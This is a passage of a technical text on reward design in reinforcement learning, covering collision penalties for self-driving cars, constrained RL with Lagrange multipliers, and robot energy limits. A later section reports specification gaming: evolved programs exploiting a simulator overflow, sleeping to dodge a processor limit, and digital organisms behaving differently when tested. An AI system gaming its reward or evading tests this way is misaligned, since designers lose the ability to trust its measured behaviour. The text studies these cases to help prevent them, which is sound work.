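For some penalties, a designer can work out what a weight implies without training anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) did this for published research on self-driving cars. It reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 of them closely. There was enough information on nine of the 10 to score two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

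A second calculation finds the risk of crashing that a reward function will tolerate. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, and suppose that every failed trip ends in a crash at the halfway point. The reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a trip. At that value of p, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the crashed trip adds half a trip more. The distance it drives per collision is therefore

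(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × the length of a trip.

Suppose a trip is 1 kilometre long, each kilometre earns 100 points, a collision deducts C points and staying parked earns nothing. A successful trip scores 100 and a crash halfway scores 50 − C. Putting these into the first equation gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100, so the break-even distance per collision is C/100 kilometres. With C = 200, driving scores more on average than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 2 kilometres. With C = 40, even a certain crash scores 10 points more than parking. To require 100,000 kilometres between collisions, the designer would have to set C to 10 million.

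None of the nine published reward functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of such a driver by multiplying the rate for Americans of that age by 37, the added risk from alcohol. Even under the most cautious reward function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, or about 74,000 times as often as the age group as a whole, and still be rated acceptable. These comparisons are rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

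A car trained with a reward function that tolerates this many crashes may have fewer. A crash also forfeits the reward for the rest of the trip, so the car will avoid one if it can do so without losing progress. The weight matters when safety and progress conflict. With C = 200, each crash loses 250 points, including the reward for the lost half of the trip. If driving faster earns one extra point per kilometre and causes one more crash every 300 kilometres, the extra crashes subtract only 0.8 points per kilometre, so driving faster increases the total reward. With C at 10 million, they would subtract over 33,000 points per kilometre.

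Some penalties have no correct weight. Of the 19 papers, 13 rewarded or penalised behaviour that is only a rough guide to good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight. Knox and colleagues contrast these with costs that people care about for their own sake, such as fuel. A correctly weighted fuel cost should hardly affect the number of collisions, because avoiding a collision is worth far more than the fuel. A penalty on changing lanes has no such weight, and at any size it discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the researchers reported that their cars failed to take the best line partly because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

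Overlapping penalties can also make a weight larger than it looks. If a reward function penalises both collisions and the cost of repairing the car, damage from a collision counts twice, while ordinary wear counts once. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, and dropping the part that the repair cost already covers. They also propose measuring the whole reward in money, which would let people check each weight against a price.

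### Why the right weight changes during training

A penalty of 10 million points might suit a finished car, but a car that is still learning would stay parked to avoid it. In the example above, a car that drives k kilometres between collisions earns about 100 − C/k points per kilometre, where C is the collision penalty. If it crashes every 2 kilometres, driving scores better than parking only when C is below 200. If it crashes every 1,000 kilometres, the limit is 100,000. For a weight to be workable, doing the task must therefore score higher than doing nothing at the controller's present ability, as well as for the best behaviour it could learn.

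Researchers sometimes defend small collision penalties on these grounds. Knox and colleagues answer that the true reward represents what people want, which stays the same even when the car drives badly. They would fix the true penalty at the start and treat anything lower as a temporary aid to learning. The weight on collisions would begin small and rise to its true value as the car improves, at which point the best policy is the one the true reward defines. Another option is to begin training with a controller that already drives fairly well.

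Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, used a rising schedule to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. When the robot exceeds a limit, such as one on joint torque, their method treats the run as if it had ended at that moment with some probability, which reduces the reward for that step and all later ones, instead of subtracting a penalty. For most limits, they raised the maximum probability steadily from 5 percent to 25 percent over the first 60 percent of training, to keep the robot from settling early into overly cautious behaviour. Their comparison runs removed some of the limits but did not test the schedule, so its contribution is unclear.

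A schedule also has drawbacks. The designer has to choose a starting value and a rate of increase as well as the final weight. If the weight rises faster than the controller improves, the controller may stop attempting the task. If it rises too slowly, the controller may spend most of its training learning habits that the final reward discourages. The training score is also harder to interpret, because the same behaviour scores lower as the weight rises.

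### Standing still or ending the run

Fourteen of Shafiee and colleagues' 27 gap-crossing robots stood still. A robot that does this may keep losing reward, because it needs torque to hold itself up. Whether it would do better to fall depends on how much reward it would lose by falling.

Suppose a robot loses an average of 0.2 reward per step, the run has no time limit and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the robot stays up, its discounted total is −0.2/(1 − 0.99) = −20. If a fall ends the run with a penalty of 10, the robot does better by falling immediately. The designer could raise the penalty for falling above 20, or add a bonus of at least 0.2 for every step the robot stays up.

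The bonus can also be too large when the controller can determine how long a run lasts. If the robot gains 0.2 per step, including the bonus, and finishing the task ends the run, carrying on forever is worth 20. The robot will put off finishing unless the reward for finishing is more than 20.

### Waiting until the last moment

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, tried to keep the penalties from competing with the task. Robots usually learn to walk by matching a commanded speed at every moment. A robot that slows down before jumping a gap then loses task reward, and any penalty on effort has to be traded against speed throughout the run. Rudin and colleagues instead gave their four-legged robot 6 seconds to reach a target up to 5 metres away and paid the task reward only in the last second. If d is the distance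 to the target in metres, that reward is proportional to

1/(1 + d²).

The robot could choose its own route and pace, so as long as it arrived on time, it could incur smaller penalties for torque, joint acceleration, collisions and abrupt actions without losing task reward.

This worked well on difficult ground. With the same penalties at the same weights, a robot trained to match a commanded speed could reliably cross gaps of up to 0.15 metres and climb stairs with steps of up to 0.22 metres. The new robot could cross gaps of up to 1.2 metres and climb steps of up to 0.4 metres. The penalties still have an upper limit, because a robot that stays 3 metres from its target already receives a tenth of the maximum task reward. Walking to the target increases its total reward only if the penalties for the walk are less than the other nine tenths.

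The new reward also led the robot to stand still for most of the run and then sprint to the target. Discounting caused this, not heavy penalties, because it shrinks a penalty more the later it comes. For example, suppose a run lasts 250 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Walking at a steady pace takes 50 steps, with a penalty of 1 per step. Sprinting takes 25 steps, with a penalty of 3 per step.

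| Plan | Total penalty | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at once, then wait at the target | 50 | 39.5 |
| Wait for 225 steps, then sprint | 75 | 6.9 |

The sprint uses 50% more of whatever the penalty measures, but the training algorithm penalizes it less than a fifth as much.

Rudin and colleagues corrected this with a stalling penalty, which applies when the robot is more than 0.5 metres from the target and moving at less than 0.1 metres per second. A robot that has arrived can wait without being penalised. The correction is crude, since a robot moving at 0.11 metres per second would avoid the penalty. It also adds another weight to choose.

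Giving the task reward only at the end of an episode also made training less stable. Early in the episode, the algorithm has to predict a reward that arrives only in the last second, and only if the robot has not crashed. Rudin and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could make a training run fail. To compensate, they doubled the number of steps each simulated robot took between updates and shortened episodes from 20 seconds to 6. They also gave a temporary bonus for moving towards the target until the robot received half of the maximum task reward.

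### Rewards for restraint

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues removed negative rewards altogether. Their reason lies in the training method, which multiplies the reward by (1 − δ) when the robot exceeds a limit, where δ is the probability that the run counts as ended. If the reward is a task term r⁺ minus a penalty λψ, the robot receives

(1 − δ)(r⁺ − λψ).

Exceeding the torque limit shrinks both the task reward and the penalty on power use. A robot that exceeds the limit is usually also using a lot of power, so the penalty is likely to be reduced when it would otherwise be large.

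They describe this as an incentive to break the limit, but breaking it increases the reward only when the total is negative. Suppose δ is 0.25. If the task term is 1 and the penalty is 0.4, exceeding the limit reduces the reward for that step from 0.6 to 0.45. If the task term is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.6, exceeding the limit raises the reward from −0.4 to −0.3. Similarly, the robot benefits from cutting the run short only if the expected reward for the rest of it is negative. This is the same problem as the robot that falls over to avoid further negative reward, except that here the robot breaks a limit instead of falling.

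Their solution is to replace each penalty with a positive reward for restraint,

exp(−ψ/μ),

where ψ is the quantity to keep low and μ is a constant that sets the scale. The reward is 1 when ψ is zero and approaches zero as ψ grows. Since every term in the total is now zero or more, exceeding a limit can never raise the robot's reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues used this form for power and for changes in action, and they rescaled their measure of stability to lie between 0 and 1 for the same reason. They argue for the change mathematically and did not train a robot with ordinary penalties for comparison.

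A reward of this shape discourages further increases in ψ less when ψ is already large. The robot loses 0.63 when ψ rises from zero to μ, but only 0.012 when ψ rises from 4μ to 5μ. An ordinary penalty would subtract the same amount in both cases. The choice of μ therefore matters as much as the weight. For power, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues set μ at half the motors' nominal peak, so that the reward changes most over the range the robot normally uses.

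The positive form doesn't stop a robot from standing still either. A motionless robot collects nearly the full reward for low power and smooth action at every step, so the reward for the task has to exceed what the robot loses by moving. The lunar robot's runs lasted a fixed 10 seconds. If they had ended when it reached the target, positive rewards at every step would also have favored arriving late.

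### When the exact weight hardly matters

Some penalties work equally well over a wide range of weights. *PolarZero* (Hong, Rini and Barletta, 2025) trained an agent to design kernels, small grids of zeros and ones used to build error-correcting codes. The agent starts with a nearly empty grid and fills it one row at a time, placing a single 1 at each step. If a completed row fails a test, the agent has to start that row again. Its main reward is for a kernel that takes little computation to decode, and it loses a penalty c for every step.

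| Penalty per step (c) | Average steps per run |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 240 |
| 0.1 | about 60 |
| 1 | about 60 |

On grids with 16 rows, each run lasted at most 250 steps. Without a penalty, the agent used nearly all of them. A penalty of 0.1 cut the length of a run by three quarters, and raising the penalty to 1 made almost no further difference.

The rules of the task may explain why. A finished kernel of this size contains 85 ones. The bottom row supplies 16 of them in advance, and the program places a few more at random, so an average of 60 steps can't be reduced much. The agent also can't quit early to avoid the penalty, as a robot can by falling, because a run ends only when the kernel is complete or the time is up. And since every kernel that passes the tests has the same number of ones, a better kernel doesn't have to take more steps than a worse one.

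Hong and colleagues still warn that too large a penalty could make the agent favour short runs over good kernels. They do not report kernel quality at c = 1, so the comparison shows only that run length was insensitive to the weight.

### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers don't calculate their weights. Knox and colleagues asked how the reward functions in their 10 main papers had been designed, and received replies about eight. In all eight cases, the designers had written a weighted sum, trained a controller, watched what it did and adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

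This procedure can fit the reward too closely to the test conditions. A weight that works for one training algorithm may work because of that algorithm's weaknesses, such as its failure to find an exploit. Comparisons between algorithms then favour the one the designer used for tuning. Knox and colleagues described this risk in 2021 but knew of no research that had measured its consequences. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and others, identifies overfitting and invalid task specifications as ways the process goes wrong.

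Training length is a likely source of trouble because designers tend to tune the weights on short runs and then train the final controller for longer. In Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment, the true reward rose early in training and fell later. A designer who tuned the smoothness penalty on short runs would have seen only the rise and might have approved a weight that failed in the final run.

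Reusing a reward function carries a similar risk, and missing details make it worse. Only one of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely fully reported its reward function, its discount factor, the conditions for ending a run and the duration of a time step. A weight means little without these. For example, a penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.5 per second if the controller acts 50 times a second, and to 1 per second if it acts 100 times a second. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the whole reward by the length of a time step, so their weights are rates per second.

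Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may tune terms whose only purpose is to speed up learning, as long as the true reward is written down separately. A designer may also change the true reward after watching a controller, if its behaviour has revealed something about what people want. They object to changing the true reward only because the algorithm learns better with different numbers.

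Another response is to treat the tuned reward as evidence of the designer's true objective instead of as the goal itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers choose a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, and that the same reward may lead to bad behaviour in a new one, such as unfamiliar terrain. In the earlier example with exploit A, any weight between 0.4 and 2.5 made the intended behaviour the best of the three options, so a designer who settled on 0.5 had no reason to prefer it to 2. Suppose that in a new place the exploit earns 14 instead of 12. At a weight of 0.5 it then beats the intended behaviour by 9.5 to 8, but at a weight of 2 it still loses. Under inverse reward design, the robot works out which true objectives would explain the designer's choice in the training environment, and in a new environment it plans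 cautiously, taking all of them into account. In the paper's experiments, approximate versions of the method helped reduce side effects and reward hacking.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely the preferences implied by a reward function match those of a person who compares sets of possible behaviours. It extends the kind of check that Knox and colleagues made with the crashed car and the parked one. A high score could mislead the designer if the person's answers do not reflect what that person wants.

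## Limits on cost instead of weights

A designer who tunes a weight by trial and error often has a target in mind, such as a robot that draws less than 3 watts, but the weight doesn't specify that target. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set the target directly as a limit on cost, and the training algorithm then adjusts how heavily the cost is penalised.

### Reward under a limit

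The usual formal model is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It takes the ordinary model of states, actions and rewards and adds a cost function and a limit d. The best policy π is the one that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected task reward over a run and J_C is the expected cost. Researchers call a policy feasible if it keeps within the limit. A designer with several costs can give each its own limit.

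In the earlier example, the intended behaviour earns 10 at a cost of 4, exploit A earns 12 at a cost of 9, and exploit B earns 11 at a cost of 3. If no run may cost more than 4, the controller can't use A, however much reward A earns. The same limit rules out the exploit that earned 20 at a cost of 7, which no weight could discourage without also making it better to do nothing. But the limit still allows B, which earns more than the intended behaviour. Any limit low enough to exclude B also excludes the intended behaviour, so the designer would need a different measure of cost that is higher for B than for the intended behaviour.

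A limit also gives the controller no reason to reduce its cost further once it is under the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and a careless version of the intended behaviour earns 10.1 at a cost of 4.9. The careless version wins, although it gains only 1 percent more reward for almost a quarter more cost. A weight is therefore better for something like fuel, where using less is always preferable. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, accept that penalties may suit such soft preferences. They argue for limits when a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because anyone can check a stated limit. Lowering a penalty's weight relaxes a requirement just as raising a limit does, but it can look like routine tuning.

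### How the multiplier finds a weight

The most common way to train under a limit is to turn it back into a penalty with an adjustable weight. The algorithm works with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or greater. For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is the best policy under the familiar composite reward r − λc. After each policy update, the algorithm measures the cost and adjusts the multiplier:

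λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)).

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is under it, but never goes below zero. Ramirez and colleagues point out that an ordinary fixed penalty is the special case where η is zero.

For example, suppose the controller can choose only among the intended behaviour, behaviour A and doing nothing, and that training always finds the best policy for the current λ. Suppose also that η is 0.03 and λ starts at zero. A exceeds the cost limit of 4 by 5, so each update raises λ by 0.15, to 0.15, 0.30 and then 0.45. Once λ is above 0.4, the intended behaviour scores higher than A, and the controller switches to it. The intended behaviour costs exactly 4, so λ stays at 0.45, and the designer has a working weight without searching for one.

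With a limit of 5, λ never settles. It ends up repeating this cycle:

| λ | Best policy | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Exploit A | 9 | +0.12 |
| 0.51 | Intended | 4 | −0.03 |
| 0.48 | Intended | 4 | −0.03 |
| 0.45 | Intended | 4 | −0.03 |
| 0.42 | Intended | 4 | −0.03 |

The average cost over the cycle is 5, exactly the limit. But if training stops when λ is 0.39, the finished controller uses A in every run.

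### Average limits and limits on every run

The cycle averages out to the best solution of the constrained problem because a CMDP limits only the expected cost. A controller that uses A in one run out of five and the intended behaviour in the other four has a mean cost of 5 and a mean reward of 10.4, compared with a reward of 10 for always using the intended behaviour. If the limit of 5 applied to each run separately, the controller could never use A.

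An average limit can fail even when it equals the cost of the intended behaviour. Under an average limit of 4, a controller could use the exploit that earns 20 and costs 7 in four of every seven runs and do nothing in the other three, for a mean reward of 11.4. If B is available alongside A, the controller does best by using B in five of every six runs and A in the sixth. Its mean reward is then 11.2, and it never does the intended task.

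These solutions depend on chance or on a schedule for switching between behaviours. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a best policy that does not choose at random, but a CMDP may not. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy, so the standard multiplier method can fail too. The paper's remedy is to let the controller observe the multipliers and to keep updating them while it operates. In the earlier example, the controller would then keep alternating between A and the intended behaviour, and its average cost would meet the limit.

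Weights have a further problem when a system has to settle on one compromise and can't mix two extremes. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with the task of choosing a number x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.6. The answer is the x at which sin x is 0.6 and cos x is 0.8. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead never finds it. If the weight c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where cos x is as large as it can be. The multiplier method found the right answer, but only with a modified update that damped its oscillations.

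If the limit matters for each run and not only on average, the designer can penalise runs that exceed it instead of penalising cost itself. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this by adding the cost so far to the state, so that the controller's actions can depend on how much of the limit is left. The method also covers risk measures such as value at risk (VaR), which can be used to cap the share of runs that exceed the limit, and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which can be used to cap the average cost of the worst runs. If at most one run in ten may cost more than 5, the controller can use A only half as often as under the average limit, and its mean reward falls from 10.4 to 10.2.

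A penalty for exceeding the limit is also easier to set than a weight on cost. Suppose the designer subtracts K from any run that costs more than 4. The intended behaviour scores 10 whatever K is, exploit A scores 12 − K, and the exploit that earned 20 scores 20 − K. Any K above 10 makes the intended behaviour better than both exploits, and no value is too high for a controller that can already do the task within the limit. A controller that is still learning could respond to a large K by standing still, as it could with any large penalty.

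### Behaviour as a percentage of time

Many costs have no obvious scale, which makes a limit as hard to choose as a weight. Roy's *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this by measuring every cost as a share of time. For each behaviour, the designer writes a detection function that returns 1 at steps where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The function's average over many steps is the fraction of time the behaviour occurs, so to keep an agent out of lava 99 percent of the time, the designer sets a limit of 0.01. This part of the thesis first appeared as *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

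The experiments involve video game characters. In the first environment, Arena, an agent must reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 percent of the time. Roy and his co-authors first tried to get this behaviour with weighted penalties. They tested every combination of seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

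| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

They then trained agents with limits and let the multipliers adjust. An agent with any one of five limits learned to reach the goal while keeping within that limit. With all five at once, the agent kept within the limits but stopped trying to reach the goal. Roy and his co-authors solved this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the goal in 99 percent of runs. The agent then learned to reach the goal within all five limits. It learned faster when they also used the multiplier on the sixth requirement as a weight on the main reward, because that reward gave feedback on progress and not only on success. The method also worked with four limits in a larger world with buildings and uneven ground, though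 training took up to 50 million steps.

The comparison favours limits, but it is uneven. The agents with five limits trained for 10 million steps, compared with 3 million for those in the two-weight grid, and the weighted rewards had no equivalent of the sixth requirement. The grid also tried only seven values per weight, so it may have missed a narrow range that works. The experiment does show clearly that each new penalty multiplied the number of training runs by seven, while each new limit required setting one more percentage.

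These percentages are still averages. If runs last 200 steps, a limit of 1 percent allows either two steps in lava in every run or 100 in one run out of fifty. The difference may not matter for a game character, but it would for a robot near a real hazard.

### Energy limits on a walking robot

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, compared a limit with a weighted penalty on a real robot, BRUCE, a humanoid that is 70 centimetres tall and weighs 4.8 kilograms. They set one limit on energy, measured as the sum of the absolute power of each motor, and another on asymmetry between the left and right legs.

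The comparison controllers used the same task rewards plus an energy penalty, with nine penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Low weights did not reduce energy use enough, and high weights made the robot prone to falling. The multiplier method kept the robot upright at the limit of 60 joules per 24-second run, or 2.5 watts.

| Walking at a target speed of 0.1 metres per second | Power with an energy penalty (watts) | Power with an energy limit (watts) |
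|---|---|---|
| In the training simulator | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| On the real robot | 3.91 | 1.75 |

The two controllers walked at nearly the same speed on the real robot and resisted pushes about equally well in simulation. With the limit, the robot bent its knees less and put its feet down more lightly, although the reward had no term for either.

The energy limit may not account for the whole difference. The penalty-trained controllers had a fixed weight of 0.1 on asymmetry, while the multiplier method adjusted that weight too. Some other pair of fixed weights might have done as well. Training with weights fixed at the multipliers' final values would help separate the benefit of finding good weights from the benefit of changing them during training. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) presents a method for walking robots based on adapting the weights in a sum of rewards and penalties as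 the robot learns.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also measured how limits affected their simulated lunar robot. With all the limits, the robot exceeded its knee torque limit 0.006 percent of the time. Without the soft limits, which it could break by losing part of its reward, it did so 13.92 percent of the time. This shows that the soft limits changed the robot's behaviour, but not that they work better than weights, because the version without them had no penalties on the same quantities instead.

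### Choosing the limit

Huang and colleagues still had to search for their limit. A controller trained without one used about 100 joules per run, so they tried 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 and chose the lowest that let the robot learn to stay upright about as quickly as it did without a limit. Five limits is not many fewer than nine weights, so the search was easier mainly because the limit was in joules, which gave them a sensible starting point and made each result easy to interpret.

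The saving can be larger when the designer already knows the target. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that needed at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven training runs, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it, whereas a constrained method can meet the target in one. The multiplier method also has a setting, the step size η, but this is usually easier to choose because it affects how training reaches the limit, not what the limit is. Huang and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and energy use settled near 60 joules each time.

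Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a controller that meets a limit in training may not meet it later. A controller that stays under 2.5 watts on a simulated flat floor could need more on a real slope.

### When the limits conflict

Limits that are each reasonable can be impossible to meet together. The lunar robot had a soft speed limit of 0.25 metres per second and 10 seconds to reach targets up to 2.5 metres away. To reach the furthest targets without speeding, it would have had to travel at the limit for the entire run. It exceeded the limit 11.58 percent of the time. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues treat this as the method working as intended, since the limit was soft. Their figures show how often the robot exceeded the limit but not by how much.

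An impossible limit does more damage when the multiplier has no upper bound. Roy and his co-authors required an agent never to touch the ground. The cost stayed above the limit, so the multiplier kept rising until the penalty dominated the reward and learning collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the weights on the task and all the limits so that they always sum to 1. This leaves the task with very little weight while the agent is breaking several limits, which is one reason they needed the extra requirement that the agent reach the goal.

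Training can fail even when the limits are compatible. Huang and colleagues had trained a successful controller with two limits. They then added three more, on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot height, set at levels that controller had already reached. A controller that nearly met all five limits therefore existed, but the robot fell much sooner in training, and none of the three algorithms they tried met the self-collision limit. They suggest that the algorithm could not predict self-collisions well from the information it had, and that a two-legged robot has fewer ways to satisfy many limits at once than a four-legged one.

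### Why multipliers oscillate

Even a single achievable limit can make training unstable. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a broadly recognised problem for methods with one multiplier. It happens because the update rule adds up past violations, so λ lags behind the cost. Suppose the cost exceeds the limit by 5, 3, 1 and then 0 at successive updates, with η at 0.1. Starting from zero, λ becomes 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. It is highest just as the cost reaches the limit, so it may push the cost well below the limit and make the controller too cautious. As λ then falls, the cost can rise past the limit again.

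Control engineers have long dealt with similar delays. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a remedy by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that adds two terms to the multiplier. One is proportional to the current violation, so it disappears as soon as the cost meets the limit. The other raises the penalty only while the cost is increasing, so it can act before the cost exceeds the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further and estimates the disturbances that affect the cost, so that the multiplier can compensate for them. Its experiments show less oscillation, but they are all in simulation.

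Giving each state its own multiplier makes the problem worse. A designer might do this to enforce a limit in every state and not just on average, and a neural network can supply the multipliers. But the network generalises between similar states, so it can wrongly penalise safe states that are close to dangerous ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* adds a term that reacts immediately to violations, to compensate for the multipliers' delay.

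## How a penalty term is itself gamed

A weight and a limit both act on the recorded cost, which a controller can lower without lowering the real cost. Under a reward of r − λĉ, where ĉ is the recorded cost, training favours any behaviour that makes ĉ small. With a limit of 5, if ĉ falls to zero, the multiplier method lowers λ at every update until the penalty disappears, however high the real cost is.

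A penalty term is also a proxy that a controller can exploit. The measurement can break down, or the controller can avoid the penalty by not doing the task. The controller can also shift what is being penalized to somewhere the formula does not cover. A penalty that compares the world with a baseline can also go wrong because of the baseline.

### A force so large that it registered as zero

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved controllers for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the controller sets the brake pressure on the drums for every 10 metres of cable. The fitness function consisted entirely of penalties, so a perfect program scored zero. A program lost points if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, the force on the cable or tape exceeded 360 kilonewtons, the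 pilot felt a deceleration above 2.8 g, or the force on the hook exceeded what the aircraft's structure could bear.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes Feldt's early attempt to evolve programs that brake aircraft with a cable. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, as a five-digit odometer does after 99,999. The simulator therefore calculated no strain on the cable, hook, aircraft or pilot, and the programs received no penalties for strain.

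If no force had acted on the simulated aircraft, it would have rolled past 335 metres and incurred the overrun penalty. The error therefore presumably affected the recorded strain more than the braking.

A heavier penalty would not have helped. Feldt doubled the maximum penalty for excessive deceleration from 1,000 to 2,000 in half the runs of his published experiment, but doubling a penalty of zero leaves it at zero. The all-penalty fitness function made the problem worse, because a broken measurement and a perfect landing both scored zero.

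More testing in the same simulator would not have exposed the error either, because a cable force of zero passes a limit of 360 kilonewtons. Feldt tested the best program from each of 80 runs on 10,000 simulated landings and recorded a pass or a fail for each landing. These 80 published programs show no sign of the exploit, since they failed 13 percent of their landings on average. Feldt calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure" because every program depends on it.

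Checking the raw numbers would have revealed the exploit. The heaviest landings involve 88.1 megajoules of energy, and absorbing that within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons. An engineer can therefore check the recorded force against the aircraft's loss of speed. If force times distance does not match the energy lost, one of the two measurements is wrong. This check is independent as long as the speed does not come from the same faulty calculation.

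### A plane that did not move

Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in Riverraid for surviving with little shooting. Some agents exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, so the plane survived without firing.

Suppose a plane earns 1 point for each time step it survives and loses 5 for each shot it fires. A plane that flies for 800 steps and fires 20 shots scores 700, while a halted plane that lasts 1,000 steps without firing scores 1,000. The halted plane would still score higher with no penalty on shooting, by 1,000 to 800, so changing the penalty's weight cannot fix the problem. Lowering the weight may get a robot moving if it stands still under a heavy penalty, because standing still gives up task reward. The halted plane gives up no reward, because the reward for survival does not require it to fly.

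*RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties that a program can verify, gives design rules for preventing this kind of inaction. The main rule is never to train on a penalty alone. In a controlled comparison, agents trained only on a penalty ended with no task success on any random seed, while agents trained without penalties kept making progress. The paper also recommends penalising harmful actions but never a failure to act, and pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative. Without the credit, learning was slower and less stable.

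These rules would not have been enough in Riverraid. The reward included a task term, but a plane could collect it without going anywhere, and a bonus for not firing would have increased the stationary plane's reward further. The fix has to change the task term itself, for example by awarding points for distance flown.

Logging the two terms separately would not have caught the exploit, because a perfect run would also show long survival and no shots. To catch it, the designer needs a measure outside the reward, such as distance or the game score.

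Running the controller outside the simulator would also reveal simulator bugs. One such bug let a simulated robot that was supposed to walk learn to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which would not work on real ground. But Krakovna and colleagues argue in their essay on specification gaming that the deeper problem behind such bugs is a false assumption. Their example is a system that manages real traffic, whose designers might wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. Testing outside the simulator removes the simulator's false assumptions, but the designer may have made others about the real world.

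### Costs that move out of the count

GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. To stop runaway computation, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. These programs stayed within the limit because sleeping uses no processor time, but they would have kept a user waiting indefinitely, which measuring elapsed time would have revealed.

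Evolved programs can also evade a penalty by behaving differently when they are tested. Charles Ofria, who studies self-copying programs called digital organisms, wanted to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady at first but then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

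Ofria then randomised the test inputs to match the normal environment, which helped but did not solve the problem. The organisms could speed up their replication by performing certain tasks, and they evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

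The traffic proxy in which Pan and colleagues counted speed only near a merge may be another case. They labelled 16 policies for this proxy, 9 of them as problematic. This is consistent with congestion moving outside the monitored stretch, though a low true reward doesn't show where the slow cars were. A designer who can't monitor every road during training could still do so for a few test runs.

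The same study found that finer control can widen the gap between what a reward measures and what its designers want. When the researchers let the self-driving cars choose their acceleration in smaller increments, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell.

A penalty term could miss some of a robot's effort or motion. If the reward penalises torque in the legs but not in an arm, the robot could swing the arm to keep its balance and use less torque in its legs. The penalty can also miss motion between measurements. If a joint vibrates 50 times a second and its speed is also measured 50 times a second, every measurement could fall at the end of a swing, where the joint briefly stops, and the recorded speed would always be zero. Measuring the speed 1,000 times a second would show the vibration, and a meter on the battery would register the arm's energy use along with that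 of the legs.

Discounting can also hide a penalty, as it did for Rudin and colleagues' sprinting robot, so the designer should log the undiscounted total as well.

### Penalties on side effects

A designer can't list everything a robot might break, so some researchers penalise change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward as

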